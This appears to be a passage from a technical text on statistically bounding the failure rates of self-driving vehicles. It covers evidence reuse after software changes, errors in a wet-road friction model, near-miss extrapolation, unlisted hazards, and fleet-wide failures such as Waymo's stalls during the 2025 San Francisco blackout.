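To compute rates for each version and condition, the operator first needs a log of miles driven, broken down by software version, map version, city, road type, weather, light and occupancy. The log should also count every encounter with particular hazards, such as stopped school buses, including the ones the vehicle handled correctly. For each failure, it should record what the policy did, whether remote staff intervened and which restrictions applied. If the definition of failure changes, the operator must rescore the old events.

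After any change, the operator decides which old evidence still counts.

| Change | Use of the old miles |
|---|---|
| None to the driving software, maps or remote assistance | Count in full for the conditions in which the fleet drove them |
| One behaviour, with paired runs showing no effect elsewhere | Start again for that behaviour; keep the rest, less an allowance for undetected effects |
| Perception, prediction or planning shared by many behaviours | Use only to set the prior confidence θ, then count new miles |
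| New city | Keep the rates by condition, estimate the mix again |
| New type of road or weather | Start from zero |

When it is unclear which row applies, the operator should choose the one that discards more evidence. The school-bus fault came from a change to shared prediction software, so it belongs in the third row even though it is known to have affected only one behaviour.

The renewed certificate should also have an expiry date, such as the start of the first winter that the data do not cover. Until then the operator can monitor failures with an anytime-valid test, but should not treat vehicles in the same storm as independent.

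The operator should narrow the operational design domain when the upper bound for a condition exceeds its limit, or when engineers have found a fault under that condition but have not yet shown that their remedy works. Waymo did this after finding that its vehicles might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). According to NHTSA, Waymo had tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps by 20 April 2026 as an interim remedy. Closing roads to the vehicles in advance is safer than relying on them to recognise the excluded condition, because these vehicles detected the water and could still drive into it.

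Narrowing the domain also changes the bound. If the old bound was p and the remaining conditions made up a share s of the old driving, the failure rate in those conditions is at most p/s. Removing the wettest 10% of miles raises a bound of 0.001 to about 0.0011, unless the log records failures in the excluded conditions.

To reopen a condition, the operator needs a new test of the remedied version, with its length and pass mark fixed beforehand. The operator would need 2,995 independent encounters without a violation, all after the remedy, to show at 95% confidence that a vehicle wrongly passes at most one stopped school bus in a thousand. The operator can stage these encounters on closed roads or run them with a safety driver, so the public doesn't bear the risk of the test.

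## When the model of uncertainty is wrong

The wet-road design meets its failure-rate limit of 0.001 per trip at 11.4 m/s, assuming friction is a Gaussian field with a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.08 and a correlation length of 50 m. If the real road differs from this model, the vehicle's failure rate can exceed the limit. Running more simulated trips will not reveal the problem, because the simulator draws its roads from the same model.

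### Errors in the wet-road model

Stopping from 11.4 m/s requires a friction coefficient of 0.165, which is 4.19 standard deviations below the mean. Halving the correlation length to 25 m doubles the bound to about 0.002.

A local change in the mean has a larger effect. Suppose trees shade 100 m of the road, and mean friction there is 0.4. The failure threshold is then 2.94 standard deviations below the local mean. The probability that friction is too low where the shade begins is 0.0016, and the expected number of times it later falls below the threshold in the shade is 0.0042. Together they add about 0.006 to the bound, which is six times the risk from the other 95% of the road.

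The third assumption is the shape of the distribution. If engineers know only the mean m and the standard deviation s, the best available limit is an inequality that Francesco Cantelli published in 1928:

P(μ ≤ m − ks) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

With k = 4.19, Cantelli's inequality allows the probability of low friction at a single point to be as high as 5.4%. The Gaussian model gives 0.0014%, nearly 4,000 times less. The 5.4% limit is attainable, because a road with friction just under 0.165 at 5.4% of its points and 0.519 everywhere else has almost exactly the assumed mean and standard deviation. If every road had low friction at 5.4% of its points, each would contain 108 m of failing surface and every trip would fail.

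No real road looks like that, but a milder departure from the model can also cause many failures. Suppose one point in 1,000 lies in an oily patch with a friction of 0.1, and the rest follow the Gaussian model. The mean and standard deviation of friction hardly change. But if the patches are 10 m long, a 2 km road has 0.2 of them on average, so about 18% of trips meet at least one and fail.

### What a survey would miss

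Eleven readings 200 m apart are not enough to distinguish a correlation length of 25 m from one of 50 m. Readings 50 m apart usually would be, because the correlation between neighbours would be 0.14 if the length were 25 m and 0.61 if it were 50 m.

The shaded stretch is harder to find. Readings taken every 200 m have an even chance of missing it. Readings inside it average 0.4, but about one in ten readings on ordinary road is that low. Even measuring every metre during one shower would not reliably identify it, because the average friction over an ordinary 100 m stretch has a standard deviation of 0.07. About one in 13 ordinary stretches falls 0.1 or more below the mean by chance, and a 2 km road contains 20 stretches of that length. Repeated surveys work better. If each shower rearranges the puddles, the ten-shower average for an ordinary stretch has a standard deviation of only 0.022,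 so a lasting shortfall of 0.1 stands out.

No realistic survey is large enough to check the tail of the distribution. Eleven readings have about a 1% chance of hitting an oily patch. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that at most one point in 72,000 is too slippery would take about 215,000 independent readings, none of them low. With readings 150 m apart, that means surveying some 15,000 wet roads. A test of whether the readings look Gaussian doesn't replace such a survey, because nearly all the readings it uses come from the middle of the distribution.

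Driving the route is not much more informative, because nobody notices a shortage of grip unless the vehicle brakes hard at that spot.

### What it costs to allow for model error

A designer who distrusts the Gaussian shape can require the limit to hold for every distribution with the estimated mean and variance. This is an ambiguity set based on moments. Unlike the divergence bounds used for a change between test and road, it needs no reference distribution. Giuseppe Calafiore and Laurent El Ghaoui showed in 2006 that a linear chance constraint over such a set requires a margin of

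√((1 − ε) / ε)

standard deviations. For a limit of 0.001 at a single point, that is 31.6 standard deviations, against 3.09 for a Gaussian. On the wet road, zero friction lies only 6.25 standard deviations below the mean, so no speed qualifies. Even at walking pace the method allows a failure probability of 2.5%.

Further knowledge shrinks the set of possible distributions. If the distribution has a single peak, the worst case at 11.4 m/s falls from 5.4% to 2.4%, which is still too high to be useful. A physical minimum on friction helps much more. If engineers can show that friction on this road never drops below 0.1, a vehicle at 8.8 m/s can always stop, whatever the distribution. Proving such a minimum may therefore be more useful than estimating the variance more accurately.

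Another response is to give each uncertain parameter an interval and calculate the resulting range of failure probabilities. This method belongs to the theory of imprecise probability, which Peter Walley set out in a 1991 book. If the engineers can defend a mean of 0.47 to 0.53, a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.09 and a correlation length of 25 to 100 m, the trip bound at 11.4 m/s ranges from 0.000004 to 0.041. A certificate has to use the upper figure, which assumes the worst value of all three parameters at once. The lower figure is still worth printing, because readers can then see that the survey leaves the bound uncertain by a factor of about 10,000.

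A Bayesian assessor replaces the intervals with a prior over the parameters and averages the bound over the posterior distribution given the survey data. If the mean and standard deviation are both estimated from eleven independent readings, with the usual uninformative prior, the bound rises from 0.001 to about 0.05. With 100 readings it is 0.0021, and with 1,000 it is 0.0011. Most of the increase comes from the chance that the true standard deviation is larger than the estimate.

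The prior matters most where the data provide little information. Eleven widely spaced readings barely constrain short correlation lengths, so the assessor's belief about them carries into the result almost unchanged. Because the bound is proportional to 1/L, where L is the correlation length, a uniform prior from 5 to 95 m gives a bound 1.6 times the one for L = 50 m, even though the prior's mean is 50 m. The models being averaged are also all Gaussian, so the averaging gives no protection against oil.

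The cheapest response is to report a bound for each of several models.

| Model of the wet road | Bound per trip at 11.4 m/s | Constant speed that meets 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.001 | 11.4 m/s |
| Correlation length 25 m | 0.002 | 10.9 m/s |
| 100 m of shade, mean friction 0.4 | 0.007 | 9.7 m/s |
| Both | 0.012 | 9.2 m/s |
| Oily patches at one point in 1,000 | 0.18 | 8.8 m/s |

The speeds differ far less than the bounds do. At 8.8 m/s the 2 km trip takes 227 seconds instead of 176, and the vehicle meets its limit under every model in the table. An operator may find the slower trip easier to accept than a long argument about which row is right. But the table covers only errors that somebody thought of, and a reader may trust a row too much because it is listed.

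### Extrapolating from near-misses

Some engineers avoid modelling the road and study how close vehicles have come to crashing. Near-misses are common enough to count, and extreme-value theory extrapolates from them to crashes. August Balkema, Laurens de Haan and James Pickands proved in the mid-1970s that, for a broad class of distributions, the amount y by which a quantity X exceeds a high threshold u follows approximately

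P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/a)^(−1/ξ)

Here a is a scale and ξ a shape parameter. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/a).

Let X be the braking a vehicle needs to avoid a collision divided by the braking available, so a crash is unavoidable once X exceeds 1. Suppose a fleet records 100 events with X above 0.7 in a million kilometres, and the fitted scale is 0.05.

| Shape ξ | Near-misses that become crashes | Crashes per million km |
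|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | none | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.9% | 1.9 |

Estimating ξ from 100 near-misses gives a standard error of about 0.1. If the best estimate is zero, every value of ξ in the table is within two standard errors of it, including the one for which crashes are impossible. With 10,000 near-misses, changing ξ by one standard error changes the estimated crash rate by only about 20%.

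The result also depends on how engineers measure closeness to a collision. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) compared several threat metrics, formulas that score this closeness. The metric based on the point at which a collision becomes unavoidable worked best and gave credible estimates. Åsljung also proposed using the method to monitor a fleet already on the road. In a hypothetical development case, this monitoring substantially reduced the risk from releasing an unsafe function, compared with waiting to count failures.

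The extrapolation assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near-misses. This assumption is reasonable for a policy that sometimes brakes late, since it will brake slightly late often and very late rarely. It fails for a policy that occasionally doesn't detect a stopped lorry at all. Such a policy has no recorded near-misses with stopped lorries, because it either sees the lorry and stops comfortably or drives into it. If it hits a lorry once in a million kilometres, the fleet in the example has 1.25 crashes per million kilometres, while the fitted curve predicts 0.25. Engineers can check the assumption by comparing the causes of crashes with the causes of near-misses, but a good policy has few crashes to compare.

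### An accident model with assumed failure rates

A more detailed model can show which assumptions matter. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) divide driving into eight states, based on whether the car is at an intersection, is travelling above 15 m/s, and must brake for a hazard. The car moves between states at random. In a braking state it may detect the hazard at once, detect it late or miss it, and each outcome has some chance of leading to an accident.

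One study estimated the transitions between states from recordings of human drivers. Of the 56 possible transitions, seven never occurred in the data and four occurred only one to four times. The study had no suitable data for the rates at which hazards turn into accidents, so it used a range of values to calculate the chance of an accident over 9,100 hours, about a year of non-stop driving.

| Assumed failure | Chance of an accident in 9,100 hours |
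|---|---|
| Perception overlooks one hazard in 1,000, policy otherwise perfect | about 0.1% serious, 0.12% minor |
| Driving policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵, perception perfect | over 3%, serious or minor |
| Driving policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶, perception perfect | well below 1% |

The paper gives the minor-accident figure for the 10⁻⁵ case as just over 0.02 in one place and 0.012 in another. Only the larger value fits the total of over 3%.

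The accident probability is nearly proportional to the policy's assumed failure rate, so a tenfold error in the rate produces a roughly tenfold error in the probability. If the rates are per hour, like the others in the model, a 3% probability corresponds to about 3,200 hours in braking states. Other inputs have little effect. When perception overlooked at most one hazard in 10,000, raising the policy's failure rate after a late detection to as much as 10⁻³ made almost no difference, because such an accident requires two failures at once.

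Popov and colleagues read the 3% as a sign of poor safety, but it amounts to about 3.5 accidents per million hours, below the limit of 10 per million that they give for matching an average German driver. Whether the policy is good enough therefore depends on how severe the accidents counted in each figure are, and the model distinguishes only fast accidents from slow ones.

The study can help decide which rate to measure most carefully, but it can't replace the measurement. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that once a fleet has driven enough to measure its accident rate directly, running the same data through their model would give a less precise estimate. They suggest using such models earlier, to divide the allowed failure rate between perception and planning. Their model also includes only one kind of hazard, which braking resolves.

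### Hazards that nobody has listed

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as a sensor dazzled by low sun. It sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them. Under the standard, developers address known unsafe scenarios by redesigning the system or restricting its use. They also search for unknown unsafe scenarios and argue that few enough remain.

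Alan Turing and Irving Good found a way to estimate how much a search has missed, which Good published in 1953. The probability that the next observation belongs to a type never seen before is approximately

(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

The share of observations whose type occurred only once in the record estimates how often a new observation will bring a new type. This is because, if one observation is removed from the record, its type is missing from the rest only if it occurred once. If 100,000 trips contain 40 types of situation that each occurred once, about 0.04% of future trips will bring a new type. An assessor who assumes that the policy fails in every new situation adds 0.0004 to the bound.

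An upper confidence bound is much higher than the estimate. In 2000, David McAllester and Robert Schapire proved a bound whose margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. For 100,000 trips, 1/√N is already 0.3%, eight times the estimate. The estimate also depends on how engineers define the types. If they count "cyclist carrying a ladder" separately from "cyclist", more types occur only once. And if one flood affects fifty trips, the log will contain fifty sightings of floods, even though there was only one flood.

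Philip Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that finding and fixing surprises may hardly improve safety if there are enough kinds of surprise, each of them rare. For example, two fleets might each meet a surprise once in 10,000 trips. If the first fleet faces ten kinds, each occurring once in 100,000 trips, its engineers will see every kind about ten times in a million trips and can fix them all. If the second faces a million kinds, each occurring once in ten billion trips, its engineers will see about 100 surprises in a million trips, nearly all different, and fixing them will remove only 0.01% of the risk.

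After a million trips, the Good-Turing estimate is practically zero for the first fleet but still one in 10,000 for the second. A developer can therefore measure Koopman's tail if it logs surprises consistently and publishes the counts. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles keep meeting situations they have no script for as the service spreads to 15 US cities. Either a heavy tail or entering new cities would produce that pattern, and only the counts could distinguish between the two explanations.

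One reply to Koopman is that a policy doesn't need a separate fix for each surprise. A vehicle that slows down for any object it can't identify can handle thousands of kinds of object, provided it recognises that something is unusual and slowing down is safe. Another reply is that a failure rate measured on the road already includes unlisted hazards, as often as they occur. The insurance institute's comparison of Waymo with human drivers didn't require a list of possible surprises. This second reply is better for common crashes, but it does not yet help with deaths or with events that happen in a city once in several years.

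### Failures shared by a fleet

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

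In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to arrive faster than the staff could handle them, and vehicles waited at intersections. The company suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of them the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops were due to traffic rather than dark signals.

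Some accounts report the number of stops as the number of vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both refer to more than 1,500 robotaxis. The Voice of San Francisco cites a Waymo spokesperson as explaining that just over 800 vehicles entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The agency cautions that its records were not meant to measure the effect of automated vehicles, and that the power cut caused much of the disruption.

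#### Why the rate per vehicle is not enough

Suppose each of 800 vehicles in a city has a probability of 0.001 of getting stuck on a given day. On average, 0.8 vehicles get stuck per day. If they get stuck independently, ten or more will get stuck on the same day about once in 70 million days. Now suppose that all 800 get stuck together on one day in 1,000 and never otherwise. The probability for each vehicle is still 0.001 and the daily average is still 0.8, but about once every three years the city has 800 stuck vehicles on its streets.

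A bound per vehicle is correct in both cases. It limits the average number of failures and leaves their spread open. If r is the correlation between two vehicles' outcomes on the same day, the variance of the number of failures among N vehicles is

N p (1 − p) (1 + (N − 1) r)

The last factor is the design effect from tests that share a map. With 800 vehicles and a correlation of r = 0.01, the variance is nine times what it would be if the tests were independent, although a correlation that small would be very hard to detect by comparing pairs of vehicles.

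Trips on the wet road can also fail together. If 1,000 trips cross it during one shower, they all meet the same slippery patches. A limit of 0.001 failures per trip allows one failure in 1,000 trips on average. In practice, no trips would fail in nearly every shower, but every trip could fail in about one shower in 1,000.

Besides weather, vehicles share software, so a software fault in one is present in all of them. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that the June 2026 construction-zone recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo vehicles. Vehicles in a fleet may also depend on the same central service. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), citing the Wuhan traffic police, reports that more than 100 vehicles of Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the evening of 31 March 2026.

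In San Francisco, the vehicles shared a limited pool of remote operators. KQED reports that Waymo has about 70 of them for some 3,000 vehicles nationwide. If all 70 were on duty and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 requests a minute. At 150 requests a minute, 600 vehicles would be waiting after an hour, each facing a wait of more than four minutes. An overload of 7% is thus enough to cause long delays, and the stopped vehicles then hold up others. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each vehicle as independent.

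Testing one vehicle at one dark intersection would not have exposed this problem, because a remote worker would have answered at once. Waymo introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment and found it effective in smaller outages. The chance of a long stop therefore depended on the sizes of the fleet and the power cut, which a per-vehicle failure rate does not include.

#### Bounding the chance of a mass failure

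An operator can define a second failure event, such as "more than 20 vehicles block traffic on the same day", and bound its probability separately. The unit of exposure is then one day of operation by the whole fleet. Three years without such an event give a 95% upper bound of about 0.27% per day, or about one event a year. Adding vehicles doesn't tighten this bound, and it can make the earlier days less relevant, because a larger fleet puts more load on the same staff.

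Staging disasters is the alternative to waiting for them, which is slow. Koopman, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), argues that regulators should require a company that mishandled a blackout to prove it can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety agency, calls for backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. SFMTA wants emergency plans that grow with the fleet and are tested in exercises with the city.

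Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that vehicles that receive this information no longer need to ask for help at dark signals. This removes the cause of the December backlog, as long as the message arrives. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) notes that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. A test of the fix should therefore switch off the traffic lights and the network at the same time.
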